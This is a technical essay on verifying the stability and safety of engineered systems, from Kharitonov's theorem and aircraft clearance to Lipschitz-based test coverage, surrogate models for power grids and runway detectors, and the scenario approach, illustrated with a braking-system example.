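The system is stable exactly when every root of p has a negative real part. Kharitonov (1978), in *The asymptotic stability of the equilibrium state of a family of systems*, a paper of three pages, considered all the polynomials whose coefficients lie between given low and high values. If the coefficients vary independently and the leading one can't be zero, the whole family is stable exactly when four of its members are. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kharitonov polynomial theory* writes them out. Starting from a₀, the coefficients take their low (L) and high (H) values in these repeating patterns:

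LLHH, HHLL, HLLH and LHHL.

A polynomial of degree 10 has 11 coefficients and therefore 2,048 corners, of which the engineer has to check four.

The result is easy to verify by hand for a cubic s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀ with positive coefficients, which is stable exactly when a₂ × a₁ > a₀. Let a₂ range from 2 to 3, a₁ from 4 to 5 and a₀ from 1 to 7. The hardest case has the lowest a₂ and a₁ and the highest a₀, which is the pattern HLLH. Since 2 × 4 > 7, the whole family is stable. If a₀ could reach 9, some members would be unstable.

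The general proof uses the values p(iω), where i is the square root of −1 and ω is a frequency. As the coefficients vary, the system can lose stability only if a root crosses the imaginary axis, and then p(iω) is zero for some ω. The even-numbered coefficients determine the real part of p(iω) and the odd-numbered ones determine the imaginary part. At each frequency, the family's values therefore fill a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides, and the values of Kharitonov's four polynomials are its corners.

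At ω = 0 the rectangle does not contain zero. For it to contain zero at a higher frequency, one of its sides would first have to touch zero. As ω rises, the value of a stable polynomial turns anticlockwise around zero. If a horizontal side touched zero, its right end would therefore be moving up and its left end down. The side would tilt, which is impossible because it is always horizontal. A vertical side cannot touch zero for the same reason.

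The requirement that the coefficients vary independently is one of the theorem's main limitations, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes. A single unknown quantity usually affects several coefficients at once. Let an unknown t between 0 and 9 enter the polynomial

s³ + (1 + t)s² + (1 + t)s + (0.5 + 10t).

At t = 0 the product 1 × 1 is greater than 0.5, and at t = 9 the product 10 × 10 is greater than 90.5, so the system is stable at both ends. At t = 4 the product is 25, which is less than the last coefficient, 40.5, so the system is unstable. It is unstable for all t between about 0.06 and 7.94, which is seven-eighths of the range.

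Kharitonov's theorem would not mislead an engineer here, because if she treated the three coefficients as independent, one of the four polynomials would combine 1 and 1 with 90.5 and fail the check. The check also rejects some stable systems, because it includes combinations that the real system can't produce. A later result, the edge theorem, covers coefficients that depend linearly on several unknowns. The engineer then has to check every point along the outer edges of the family, not just the corners. In the example, the only edge is the whole range of t.

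### Interval matrices

Engineers often describe a linear system by a matrix whose entries give how strongly each variable affects the rate of change of the others. If they know each entry only to within an interval, they have an interval matrix. A natural guess is that the whole family is stable if all its corner matrices are.

The guess is wrong, even for a 3×3 matrix with one unknown entry. The matrix with rows (−t, 1, 0), (9, 0, 1) and (−9.5, −10, −1) has the polynomial above as its characteristic polynomial. It is stable at both corners, t = 0 and t = 9, but unstable for most values of t between them.

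Specialists have disagreed about which checks are enough. *Stability of a polytope of matrices* (Barmish, Fu and Saleh, 1988) gave counterexamples to three conjectures that others had carried over from polynomials to matrices. In *Comments, with reply, on "Stability of a polytope of matrices"* (Soh, Foo and colleagues, 1989), two critics objected that one counterexample did not refute the conjecture about interval matrices, and Barmish and his co-authors replied that it was valid. Other authors later claimed that checking a finite number of matrices could determine whether a whole family was stable, but *Comments on "Necessary and Sufficient Vertex Solutions for Robust Stability Analysis"* identified flaws in the proof and found the result incorrect as stated. An evaluator who relies on corners should therefore be able to name the theorem that covers her family of systems.

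### Clearing an aircraft to fly

Before a new aircraft flies, engineers have to show that its control software keeps it stable at every speed and altitude it may reach, a process called clearance. Clearing fighters is particularly laborious because they carry many combinations of weapons and fuel tanks, each of which changes the aircraft's mass and centre of gravity.

In the early 2000s, European aircraft manufacturers usually chose a grid of speeds and altitudes and, at each grid point, tested every combination of the extreme values of the uncertain quantities. This did not guarantee finding the worst case, which could lie inside the ranges or between grid points. To analyse stability, engineers approximate the aircraft at each grid point by a linear system with uncertain entries, and such a system can be unstable at intermediate values even if it is stable at every combination of extremes.

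Varga, an engineer at the German Aerospace Center, used an optimisation program to search for the worst case instead. He applied it to HIRM+RIDE, an aircraft model paired with a particular control law, and judged the approach promising for problems with many uncertain quantities. In other work from that period, engineers tracked the stability of a detailed aircraft model as conditions changed continuously. They found a worse combination of uncertainties than the conventional check had found, so that check could miss the worst case, though the worse combination may still have been on the boundary.

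Kharitonov's theorem replaces the search with a proof that covers the whole family. *Clearance of a Small Scale Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, by Corraro, De Lellis and colleagues, compares the main methods of this type for aircraft that depend heavily on their control software. It also proposes a new algorithm to handle detailed models with a reasonable amount of computation.

A further difficulty is that uncertain quantities can depend on each other. Filling a fuel tank makes an aircraft heavier and moves its centre of gravity, so the corner that combines the weight of a full tank with the balance of an empty one does not exist. The standard tools assume that the quantities are independent. Kassarian, Sanfedino and colleagues (2025) extend these tools to dependent quantities in *Robust H∞ control and worst-case search in constrained parametric space*. They prove that a widely used optimisation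 algorithm converges to points that meet the usual mathematical conditions for a local worst case. A worse point may still exist elsewhere, so the search does not certify the worst case.

### What the state leaves out

A proof that a system stays in a set does not show that it behaves well there. A car that always keeps its 2 m reserve satisfies Nagumo's condition even if it sometimes brakes to a halt on an empty motorway. If that is dangerous, the engineers have to rule it out in the requirement and find a new set. Weng and colleagues point out that even the states from which a collision is inevitable can form an invariant set, because a car that enters them cannot leave.

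Both Nagumo's theorem and the boundary-layer theorem also assume that the state includes everything in the system that affects what happens next. In the braking example, suppose the evaluators describe the state by only the gap and the closing speed. The system also stores whether it is tracking the car ahead. On a run that starts at 52.2 m, it loses track, and the gap closes to 15 m without any braking. The evaluators have hundreds of clean tests at such gaps, but all of them began there with the car ahead in view. A car that reaches 15 m after losing track has the same gap and may have the same closing speed, but none of the short-range tests included its full state.

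If the evaluators add the tracking status to the state, a boundary check can reveal the danger without any test near 52 m. At a gap of 42 m and a closing speed of 20 m/s, a car that is tracking brakes and stays in the set, while one that has lost the track keeps its speed and leaves the set. To run this check, the evaluators need to know that the tracking status exists and be able to start a test with the track already lost. Weng and colleagues assume that a run can start from any state, but acknowledge that this is not strictly true of real-world tests.

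The engineers might restrict the safe set to states in which the system is tracking, but they would then have to show that it never loses track anywhere in that set. At 52 m the system goes from tracking to not tracking in a single step. At moderate closing speeds, that gap is tens of metres from the gap at the set's boundary. The limit on step size does not hold for this change, so tests can find it only at ordinary following distances.

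## How far one test result carries

Drivers can switch on the braking system at any gap between 30 and 80 m, so evaluators can't test every case. The number of tests they need depends on what each result implies about nearby gaps. If they record only that the car passed at 60 m, they can't infer anything about 60.1 m. If they also record that it stopped with 26 m to spare, a collision at 60.1 m would require that margin to fall by 26 m when the gap changes by only 10 cm. An evaluator who can rule out such drops can extend each result to a range of untested gaps.

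### The Lipschitz radius

The Lipschitz constant L is an upper bound on how fast the margin can change per unit of distance between inputs. For any two inputs x and y,

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖,

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. If a test at x gives the margin g(x), the margin at y can be lower by at most L times the distance:

g(y) ≥ g(x) − L · ‖x − y‖.

The right-hand side stays above zero as long as the distance is less than g(x)/L, so one passing test certifies every input closer to x than that, even in the worst case.

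Suppose the evaluators believe L = 2 for the brakes, so changing the starting gap by 1 m changes the margin by at most 2 m. A test at 48 m that leaves a margin of 20 m covers 10 m on each side, from 38 to 58 m. A test at 10 m that leaves a margin of 1 m covers only half a metre on each side.

Suppose also that, outside the faulty band, the margin is half the starting gap minus 4 m, so it rises from 1 m at the shortest gap to 46 m at the longest. Eight tests are enough to cover the whole operating domain, at gaps of 10.6, 12.3, 15.1, 19.8, 27.6, 40, 61 and 90 m. Half of them are below 20 m, which is only a ninth of the range. Evenly spaced tests would have to be about 1.3 m apart throughout to cover the shortest gaps, so the evaluators would need 68 of them. If the evaluators really know L, they therefore have a good reason to test densely near the constraint boundary and sparsely elsewhere.

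Where the margin is g(x), neighbouring tests can be about 2g(x)/L apart. That distance shrinks to zero as the margin does, so no finite number of tests can certify every input up to the constraint boundary. With one input, extending the domain to begin at 8.02 m, where the margin is 1 cm, would take only about nine more tests. With three inputs, certifying down to a margin of 1 cm instead of 1 m takes roughly 10,000 times as many tests, because they have to be a hundred times closer together in both directions along the boundary.

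### Fewer samples for a quadrotor

*Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt, 2017) applies this rule to keep a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, from crashing while it learns to correct an inaccurate model of its own flight. As in the invariance theorems, a function h is zero or above in the safe set. At every state in the set, the controller must be able to keep h from falling faster than γh, where γ is a fixed positive number.

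Let c(x) be the slack in that condition at state x, defined as the highest rate of change of h that the controller can achieve against the worst plausible unknown forces, plus γh(x). The condition holds at x if c(x) ≥ 0, so c replaces the safety margin. The Lipschitz constant of c is K, which equals the Lipschitz constant of the rate of change of h plus γ times the Lipschitz constant of h.

Lemma 3.1 in the paper concerns a grid on which every state is within τ/2 of some grid point. If

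c(x) ≥ K · τ at every grid point,

the condition also holds at all the states in between. The threshold is twice as high as it needs to be, since c can fall by at most K · τ/2 on the way from the nearest grid point. Proposition 3.2 applies the same reasoning to one state at a time. If c(x) ≥ K · r, the condition holds everywhere within a distance r of x, and the algorithm can skip every grid point in that neighbourhood. Most of its checks are calculations, because the drone only has to fly to the states where its model is least certain.

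The confidence level affects the radius through c(x). A Gaussian process, a statistical model fitted to the measurements so far, gives a best estimate of the unknown forces at each state and a standard deviation σ(x). The plausible range is the estimate plus or minus k standard deviations, where k = 2 corresponds to 95.5% confidence and k = 3 to 99.7%. Taking the worst value in that range subtracts k · |∇h| · σ(x) from the slack. Suppose the slack without this term is 5, |∇h| · σ(x) is 1 and K is 2. The radius is then (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5 at k = 2 and (5 − 3)/2 = 1 at k = 3. Greater confidence therefore requires denser sampling, but new measurements lower σ(x) and widen the radius again.

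Those percentages apply to one state at a time, but the lemma applies them to the whole set. If the range at each of 1,000 grid points had a 4.5% chance of being wrong, about 45 would be wrong on average, and the lemma requires all 1,000 to be right. Adding up the error probabilities shows that k would have to be about 4 to guarantee 95.5% for all 1,000 points at once.

Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated drone that was 1.4 times as heavy as modelled and flew in a constant, unknown wind. The drone had to stay inside an ellipsoid while the algorithm learned how fast it could safely move up and down. The algorithm sampled much more densely near the top and bottom of the ellipsoid than near the middle. It also sampled downward speeds more densely than upward ones, perhaps because the propellers cannot produce reverse thrust. The highest vertical speed it certified more than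 tripled, and the drone never left the certified region. But the paper gives no values for the Lipschitz constants, so readers cannot check whether the samples were as close together as the proof requires.

### Where the constant comes from

All eight tests of the braking system would pass. The test at 61 m leaves a margin of 26.5 m, so with L = 2 it certifies every gap from about 48 to 74 m. The fault at 52 m lies inside that range, so the certificate is false.

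The mistake is in the value of L. At the sensor switch, the margin drops from 22 m to zero or below at a single point. No finite L is large enough, because two gaps on either side of that point can be so close together that the drop exceeds L times the distance between them. If the software switched gradually over a 1 cm change in the gap, L would be about 2,200. Covering the domain would then take about 8,400 tests, spaced closely enough to hit the fault.

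An evaluator who knows where the margin jumps can divide the domain at those points and apply the rule to each piece. For the brakes, she has to know about the jumps at both ends of the faulty band. If she divides the domain only at 52 m, a test at 66 m still appears to cover the fault.

Measuring L from test results can badly underestimate it, because the margin may change most steeply between the tests. The measured value is the largest slope between any two tests, which is their difference in margin divided by the distance between them, so it can't exceed L. In the braking example, every pair of tests that misses the fault gives a slope of exactly 0.5. With L = 0.5, a single test at 60 m would seem to cover every gap from 8 to 112 m, and therefore the whole operating domain. More tests that miss the fault would give the same value. A safety factor would not help either, since L = 2 is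 already four times the measured slope.

Physical knowledge is a better source. The forces on a drone usually change gradually with its speed and tilt, and Wang and colleagues assume that the unknown part of these forces is Lipschitz continuous. They say they need this assumption to generalise from states the drone has explored to states it has not.

Engineers can derive a valid L for a neural network from its weights. Each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a certain factor, and the product of these factors is a valid L. For ten layers with a factor of 2 each, the product is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The true value may be far smaller, because the difference that one layer stretches most may not be the one that the next layer stretches most. If the evaluators had to use 1,024 as L for the margin, a test with 20 m to spare would cover only about 2 cm on each side.

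Long runs cause the same problem. Suppose a controller acts ten times a second, and each step can increase the difference between two runs by up to 5%. After ten seconds, the engineers can prove only that the difference has grown by a factor of at most 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. The runs may converge, as they do when a controller corrects its errors, but the engineers would need a different proof to rely on that.

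### The cost of covering a set

Evaluators who use a fixed spacing need about volume / (2δ)ⁿ tests, the number given earlier for equal cells of half-width δ in n dimensions. The tests certify the whole set if the margin at the centre of every cell is above L · δ, where distance is the largest difference in any one input. With sides of length 1 and δ = 0.05, as before, evaluators need 1,000 tests in three dimensions and ten billion in ten. At one simulated test per second, ten billion tests take about 317 years.

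If the evaluator can prove a smaller L, she needs fewer tests, and the reduction grows with the number of dimensions. The smallest margin limits how wide the cells can be. Halving L doubles that limit, so in ten dimensions she needs 1/1,024 as many tests.

Without a margin requirement, a full set of tests supports a weaker claim. Weng and colleagues call a set "δ-almost" invariant if a system that starts at the centre of any cell moves to a state inside the covering. Their definition places no condition on the other states in the cell. A smaller δ leaves less room for an untested failure but does not eliminate it.

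Cells can be wider in some directions than in others. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, allow a separate δ for each dimension, because a state can combine positions that vary widely with angles that vary little. This can greatly reduce the number of tests when some inputs hardly affect the margin. If seven of ten inputs matter so little that one cell can span their whole range, the number falls from ten billion to 1,000. The evaluators then have to show that those seven inputs have so little effect, and they can't do that with tests that hold those inputs fixed.

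For a statistical certificate, the number of failure-free random tests needed to certify a given failure rate doesn't grow with the dimension. A covering argument can also require few tests when the goal is statistical. Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2025), in *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based Reinforcement Learning*, study a controller that chooses its actions by simulating them under M randomly drawn disturbances. M must be large enough that an action with too high a failure rate is unlikely to look safe in all M simulations.

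The proof uses a Lipschitz constant to divide the possible actions into cells. Each disturbance tests all the cells at once, so the chance that any bad cell goes undetected is at most the number of cells times a quantity that shrinks exponentially as M, the number of disturbances, grows. The required M therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of cells. With 20 cells per dimension, a failure rate of at most 1% and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 378,000 disturbances in three dimensions and 797,000 in ten, while the number of cells rises from 8,000 to ten trillion. This slow growth applies to choosing an action under random disturbances. An evaluator who wants a worst-case certificate for a set of states still has to cover those states.

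### What a coverage figure supports

With a valid L, evaluators could define coverage as the share of the domain within g(x)/L of a passing test at x, and all of that share would be certified. Most coverage figures are based on a weaker definition.

Coverage is often measured as the share of grid cells that contain at least one test. In *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured it for a simulated eye-surgery robot that has to withdraw a needle through a fixed opening without touching the surrounding tissue. Two angles and a depth describe the needle's starting position. The researchers divided the feasible positions into 5,075 cells, with angles about 0.8 degrees apart and seven depths, and ran a test in every cell. Coverage was therefore 100%, and 458 tests failed. The researchers sorted the failures by the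 needle's path up to its first violation and found three patterns.

They also used a genetic algorithm, a search that varies and recombines earlier tests and favours those that led to failures. It visited only 11.72% of the cells in an average run but found seven patterns, including four that the complete sweep had missed. The search had an advantage in this comparison because it ran 18,412 tests over four runs and started with information from earlier trials about where failures were likely. With the same number of tests but without that information, random testing found six patterns at 52% coverage.

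Jiang and colleagues conclude that coverage alone is "insufficient to guarantee controller safety", because different positions in one cell can lead to different failures. A test shows only how the robot behaved from one position in the cell. To extend a pass to the rest of the cell, they would need a margin and a Lipschitz constant, but their tests record only a pass or a failure. The complete sweep failed 9% of its tests, compared with 3.4% of the random tests on the same robot, so the share of cells that fail can't be used as a failure rate either.

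Broad testing can also miss a fault near a limit. An earlier version of the robot's controller had a defect that appeared only when two motors approached the ends of their ranges. Random tests failed at almost the same rate on the defective version (3.33%) and the repaired one (3.39%). The genetic search ran more than 13 times as many tests near those motor limits as random testing did, and its failure rate was 1.8 percentage points higher on the defective version than on the repaired one. The controller had other faults that cause the same kinds of failure, so the researchers could not tell which failures the defect had caused.

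Sometimes a coverage figure reflects little more than the number of tests. On a second robot, 68,918 random tests reached 63.78% of 68,334 cells. When there are as many random tests as equally likely cells, the tests reach about 63% of the cells (1 − 1/e) by chance alone, so the figure would be nearly the same for a safe robot and a dangerous one.

Evaluators can instead measure how many of a system's known failures a search comes close to. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 failures of each test system by plain random sampling. They drew a neighbourhood around each failure, extending to the fifth-nearest of the other failures. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one of 1,000 samples from the search.

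One of the systems Delecki and colleagues tested was a simulated lunar lander that fails if it touches down outside its landing pad. Adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely failure, produced failures in 91.2% of its samples but covered only 3.1% of the known failures, because it had found many versions of much the same crash. Their own method trains a generative model to produce a wide range of failures. It produced failures in fewer samples, 66.7%, but covered 87.6% of the known ones.

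High coverage of this kind is evidence that a search can find varied failures, which makes a later search that finds no failures more informative. It isn't direct evidence that a system is safe, and measuring it takes a lot of computation. The lander fails about once in 1.8 million landings, so collecting the 1,000 known failures took two billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. Even with 1,000 failures, a type that makes up one in 1,000 of all failures has a 37% chance of not appearing among them, in which case the measure would not account for it.

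A bolder approach is to extrapolate from the part of the system that the tests have reached. Sundell, Lundqvist and Forsberg, in *Safety-Critical Software*, estimate the probability that a random input triggers a fault that the testers haven't yet found. Suppose N random tests produce F failures from U distinct faults, and the tests reach a share s of the input space. Their estimate is

s · λe^(−λ) + (1 − s) · F/N, where λ = U²/(F · N).

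The first term is for the tested part. It is small when a few faults caused most of the failures, because the testers have then probably found the faults that occur often. The second term is for the untested part, where all the faults remain, and is calculated on the assumption that they are as common there as in the tested part.

With 10,000 tests, 100 failures, 60 distinct faults and a quarter of the input space sampled, the estimate is 0.84%. The untested part contributes 0.75 percentage points of that, so about nine-tenths of the estimate depends on assuming that the tested quarter is representative.

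Sundell and colleagues applied the formula to an electronic-warfare system used in fighter jets and other military aircraft. They ran 85 sets of random tests on one version of the software, each with 2,000 to 122,000 tests. They used the share of conditions and decisions in the code that the tests exercised, which ranged from 9% to 61%, as a proxy for s. The total of detected and undetected faults should have been the same every time. The 85 estimates of it had a standard deviation of 30% of their mean, so they roughly agree with one another. But nobody knows the true value, and all the estimates could be wrong in the same direction if the test sets missed the same code.

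In the project, purely random signals reached only 42% of the functions in one main module, because the software checks for particular shapes, such as sine waves, that random numbers almost never form. After the researchers added those shapes, the tests reached 96%. More than three million simulations never called the remaining 4%, which lay behind a condition with the programmer's comment "This should not happen". Running more tests of the same kind added practically no coverage.

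Faults may also cluster. Sundell and colleagues cite evidence that 80% of faults can lie in 20% of the code, though they expect faults to be spread more evenly in safety-critical software because its development standards are strict. The software in their own case study was of low to medium criticality.

The assumption is even harder to defend when evaluators choose the tested part because they expect failures there. If they are right, extrapolation overestimates the failure rate in the rest of the system. In the braking example they were wrong, and their 900 tests between 10 and 20 m produced no failures. F/N is therefore zero, and extrapolation would predict no failures at the gaps where drivers use the system.

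## Predicting the interior from tests near the boundary

Extrapolating a failure rate uses only the number of failures. Evaluators can also use where the failures happened, by fitting a surrogate model, which takes little compute and predicts the result of a test without running it. They use the surrogate to classify untested inputs as safe or unsafe, then run most of the real tests where the two groups meet, because the surrogate is most likely to be wrong there.

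Tests near a constraint boundary can predict behaviour in the interior when the safety margin changes continuously. If a path from an input that passed its test to an untested one never meets the boundary, the margin never reaches zero along it, so the untested input is safe too. An evaluator who has traced the whole boundary therefore needs only one test in each region it encloses. She must have found every piece of the boundary, but she doesn't need to know how fast the margin changes, as she would for a Lipschitz radius.

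Thams, Venzke and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Database Generation for Data-driven Security Assessment of Power Systems*, show how few tests this could take. They modelled a power grid with 14 buses, the junctions that connect lines, generators and consumers. With generator outputs in steps of 1 MW, the grid has about 2.5 million operating points for one pattern of demand. An operating point is secure if small disturbances die away fast enough, even after a line fails. The measure is the damping ratio of the most persistent oscillation,

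ζ = −σ / √(σ² + ω²),

where σ is the rate at which the oscillation grows (negative if it shrinks) and ω is its frequency. At the required minimum of 3%, each swing is about 17% smaller than the one before.

The researchers checked all 2.5 million points, which took more than nine hours on 20 processor cores. Only 1,457 points, or 0.06%, had a damping ratio in the band between 2.75% and 3.25%. Anyone who knew those points could classify the rest, as long as the ratio always changes by less than half a percentage point in a 1 MW step. Otherwise, a secure point could have an insecure neighbour with neither in the band. But the researchers knew they had found all 1,457 only because they had checked every point. A 162-bus grid has 7.6 × 10²⁹ points at the same spacing, so nobody can check whether a search there has found the whole boundary.

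### Letting the surrogate choose the tests

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses the surrogate to choose each new test. Its main case is a neural network that detects the runway in camera images during landing. The two inputs are the approach angle, from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. A flight simulator generates an image for each pair of values, and a test fails if the network misses the runway.

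The surrogate is a Gaussian process, like the quadrotor's model of unknown forces. Here its estimate f(x) runs from 0 (pass) to 1 (failure), and its standard deviation σ(x) is larger where there are few tests nearby. The predicted boundary lies where f(x) = 0.5. Each round of the program adds three tests:

- The exploration rule picks an input where σ(x) is large.
- The boundary rule picks the input with the highest value of [f(x)(1 − f(x)) + 0.1σ(x)] · p(x)^(1/(αt)). Here p(x) is how likely the input is in use, t is the number of the round and α is a constant.
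- The failure rule draws an input at random from those that the surrogate expects to fail, in proportion to p(x).

In the boundary rule, the product f(x)(1 − f(x)) is 0.25 on the predicted boundary and only 0.09 where f(x) is 0.9. The exponent on p(x) shrinks each round, so p(x) gradually loses its influence. The program therefore starts with the parts of the boundary that matter most in use and refines the rest later. The influence of p(x) shrinks in the same way in the exploration rule. The program runs the three tests on the real network, fits the surrogate again and starts the next round.

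After the last round, the program evaluates the surrogate on a grid of 500 × 500 inputs. The estimated failure rate is

(sum of p(x) over grid points with f(x) ≥ 0.5) / (sum of p(x) over all grid points).

This step needs no further tests of the network. For the runway detector, 333 rounds produced 999 tests, of which 571 failed. The failure rate estimated from these rounds was 0.58%. At that rate, 999 approaches drawn at random from the assumed pattern of use would have produced about six failures.

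The estimate settled after just over 400 tests, but the true rate is unknown, so this shows only that new tests had stopped changing the surrogate's prediction. Moss and colleagues also warn that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed pattern of landings, which they did not derive from flight data. They say their method supplements the US certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

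### Decision trees for power grids

Grid operators would like a surrogate because simulating every possible situation takes too long. Thams and colleagues collected training data for one with "directed walks". Each walk starts at an operating point and changes the generator outputs in the direction that moves the damping ratio toward 3% fastest. The steps get shorter as the ratio approaches 3%, and once it is between 2.75% and 3.25%, the program also checks the neighbouring points.

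On the 162-bus grid, the walks found 183,295 points in the band in 37 hours. Importance sampling, which here means drawing new samples mostly from places where earlier ones had landed near the boundary, found 901 in about 36 hours. The researchers then trained a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, on all the points from each method. On a common set of 90,000 test points, the tree trained on the walks' points classified 85.91% correctly, and the tree trained on importance sampling's points classified 73.00% correctly. The correlation between predictions and true classes was 0.62 for the walks' tree and −0.09 for the importance-sampling tree, which was therefore no better than guessing despite its 73.00% accuracy.

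That test set mixed points near the boundary with points far from it. Giraud, Charles and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment*, tested whether a tree trained mostly near the boundary also works elsewhere. They used a 39-bus and a 162-bus grid, and called a point secure if it respected all operating limits, such as voltages and line flows, and had a damping ratio of at least 3%. For each grid they compared three training sets of 10,000 points:

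- Evenly spread samples covered the whole input space. For each sample that broke an operating limit, the researchers added the nearest point that broke none.
- Importance samples came from a bell-shaped distribution that the researchers fitted to the few early samples in the band (110 on the smaller grid and 138 on the larger) and then narrowed.
- Directed walks began at 4,000 points, after a preliminary step had ruled out large areas where every point breaks an operating limit. On the two grids, 85% and 79% of the resulting points lay in the band.

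They trained a tree with at most five levels of questions on three-quarters of each set and kept the last quarter for testing. An additional test set held points from the directed walks with damping ratios between 2.9% and 3.1%. The score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of secure points that the tree recognises, FP the number of insecure points that it accepts, and FN the number of secure points that it rejects. A perfect tree scores 1.

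| Grid | Training set | Tested on evenly spread points | Tested on importance samples | Tested on directed walks | Tested at 2.9–3.1% damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39-bus | Evenly spread | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 39-bus | Importance samples | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 39-bus | Directed walks | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 162-bus | Evenly spread | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 162-bus | Importance samples | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
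| 162-bus | Directed walks | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The trees trained on directed walks scored 0.95 and 0.99 on evenly spread points, so concentrating the training data near the boundary did little or no harm elsewhere. The trees trained on evenly spread points scored only 0.67 and 0.42 close to the boundary. All six trees scored at least 0.95 on evenly spread points, so on these grids such points are easy to classify whichever training set was used, and directed walks help mainly near the boundary.

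The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of boundary points. Between 15% and 21% of the points from the walks lay outside the band, so each tree probably trained on more than 1,000 such points. The evenly spread set also contains boundary points, since the nearest permitted point to one that breaks a limit lies on the edge of the permitted region. Giraud and colleagues conclude that describing the whole input space also requires points further from the boundary.

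Most of the trees' errors fell close to a damping ratio of 3%. Operating limits usually caused the errors at higher ratios, and damping alone rarely did. The walks measure closeness by damping, so a point can count as far from the boundary even when its voltage is at the limit.

Concentrating test points on the wrong part of a boundary can be worse than spreading them evenly. On the 39-bus grid, the tree trained on importance samples scored 0.67 on the directed walks, compared with 0.78 for the tree trained on evenly spread points. Giraud and colleagues suggest that the importance samples had biased the tree towards particular regions. In some of their plots for the 162-bus grid, the importance samples clustered around one stretch of the boundary. In one plot, the directed walks also missed part of the boundary.

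Class balance mattered almost as much as the position of the points. Giraud and colleagues took points from another set of directed walks on the 162-bus grid, which had unequal numbers of secure and insecure points. They trained one tree on a random selection and another on equal numbers of each class. Balancing raised the score from 0.90 to 0.97 on evenly spread points and from 0.59 to 0.85 on points close to the boundary. A tree trained on few examples of one class can make few training errors by mostly predicting the other. If a system has passed every test, the evaluator has no failures to train on, and a surrogate fitted to the results would classify every input as safe.

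F1 also penalises accepting an insecure point and rejecting a secure one equally. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 secure points. A tree that accepts all of them but also accepts 105 insecure points scores 0.95, and so does a tree that rejects 95 secure points and accepts no insecure ones. A grid operator could safely rely on the second tree's approvals at those points, but not on the first's.

### A failure region that nobody has found

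A surrogate can locate one failure boundary precisely and miss another. Suppose the evaluators of the braking system extend their tests down to a gap of 5 m and find that the cars touch at gaps of 8 m or less. They fit a surrogate that locates this boundary to the nearest millimetre and classifies every longer gap as safe. The surrogate correctly classifies about 99.5% of the gaps between 5 and 100 m, but it predicts no failures between 30 and 80 m, where the system fails 1% of the time.

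Moss and colleagues measured the same effect on an artificial problem with two separate square failure regions, one less likely in use than the other. When the boundary rule alone chose all 90 tests, the estimated failure rate was off by 94% of its true value. The surrogate still classified 96% of the input space correctly, but this is only slightly better than labelling everything safe, which would be about 95% correct because failures fill only about 5% of the space. The most probable failure the boundary rule found was about a tenth as probable as the one the three rules found together. The search had therefore probably traced one square and missed the likelier one.

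The exploration rule alone reduced the error to 4.4%, and all three rules together reduced it to 3.6%. With 999 tests, the three rules reached an error of 0.7%, compared with 17% for the same surrogate fitted to uniformly random tests. Testing near the boundary can therefore greatly improve an estimate, but only after exploration has found all the regions that matter.

Directed walks can find a failure region from further away than a single test can. A walk finds the region if it starts at a point where following the damping ratio leads to the region's boundary. If such points make up 0.1% of the search space, there is about a 2% chance that 4,000 random starting points will miss them all. If they make up 0.01%, the chance is 67%. Thams and colleagues spread their starting points evenly to reduce this risk. In the braking example, a walk would find the fault only by landing in the faulty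 band by chance, as a falsification program would.

When a system contains machine learning, there may be no boundary that encloses an entirely safe region. Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, look for the combinations of traffic scenario and component behaviour that make a self-driving car unsafe. They argue that it is unrealistic to call any region entirely safe or unsafe, because their simulator moves pedestrians at random and a neural network can respond very differently to similar inputs. They therefore define the boundary by a threshold probability of violation. If that threshold were 10% and the probability changed continuously, tracing the boundary would show that the probability stays below 10% in the enclosed region, but the system could still fail in 9% of runs there.

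### From an accurate surrogate to a certificate

Giraud and colleagues could report how well their trees classify distant interior points because they had simulated those points. An evaluator who doesn't sample the interior may well predict its behaviour accurately, but she has no measurement of that accuracy.

She can turn the prediction into a statistical certificate by splitting the failure rate in use into two parts:

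P(failure) ≤ P(predicted unsafe) + P(predicted safe, but fails).

A tester can calculate how often the surrogate predicts failure by running it on as many inputs as she likes. Measuring how often the system fails on inputs the surrogate classifies as safe requires real tests on such inputs, drawn independently from those that occur in use. If the surrogate predicts failure on 0.5% of inputs and 3,000 of these real tests all pass, the system's failure rate is at most 0.6% with 95% confidence.

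The 0.58% for the runway detector estimates only the first term. The program chose its 999 tests to improve the surrogate, so they are not a random sample of the approaches that the surrogate classifies as safe. In the braking example, the first term is zero and the second is 1%. Testing about 300 gaps drawn from real use would have a 95% chance of revealing the fault, with or without a surrogate.

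### The scenario approach

With the scenario approach, engineers can also use the same random samples to choose a design and get a guarantee for it. At first, the approach seems to show that only the samples near a limit matter.

Suppose engineers must decide how far from the car ahead the brakes should start to act. They simulate N random approaches, note the distance each one needs, and choose the shortest distance c that is enough for all of them. The most demanding approach alone determines c, so they could delete all the others and get the same c. Engineers call that approach's constraint active, meaning that c would change if they removed it.

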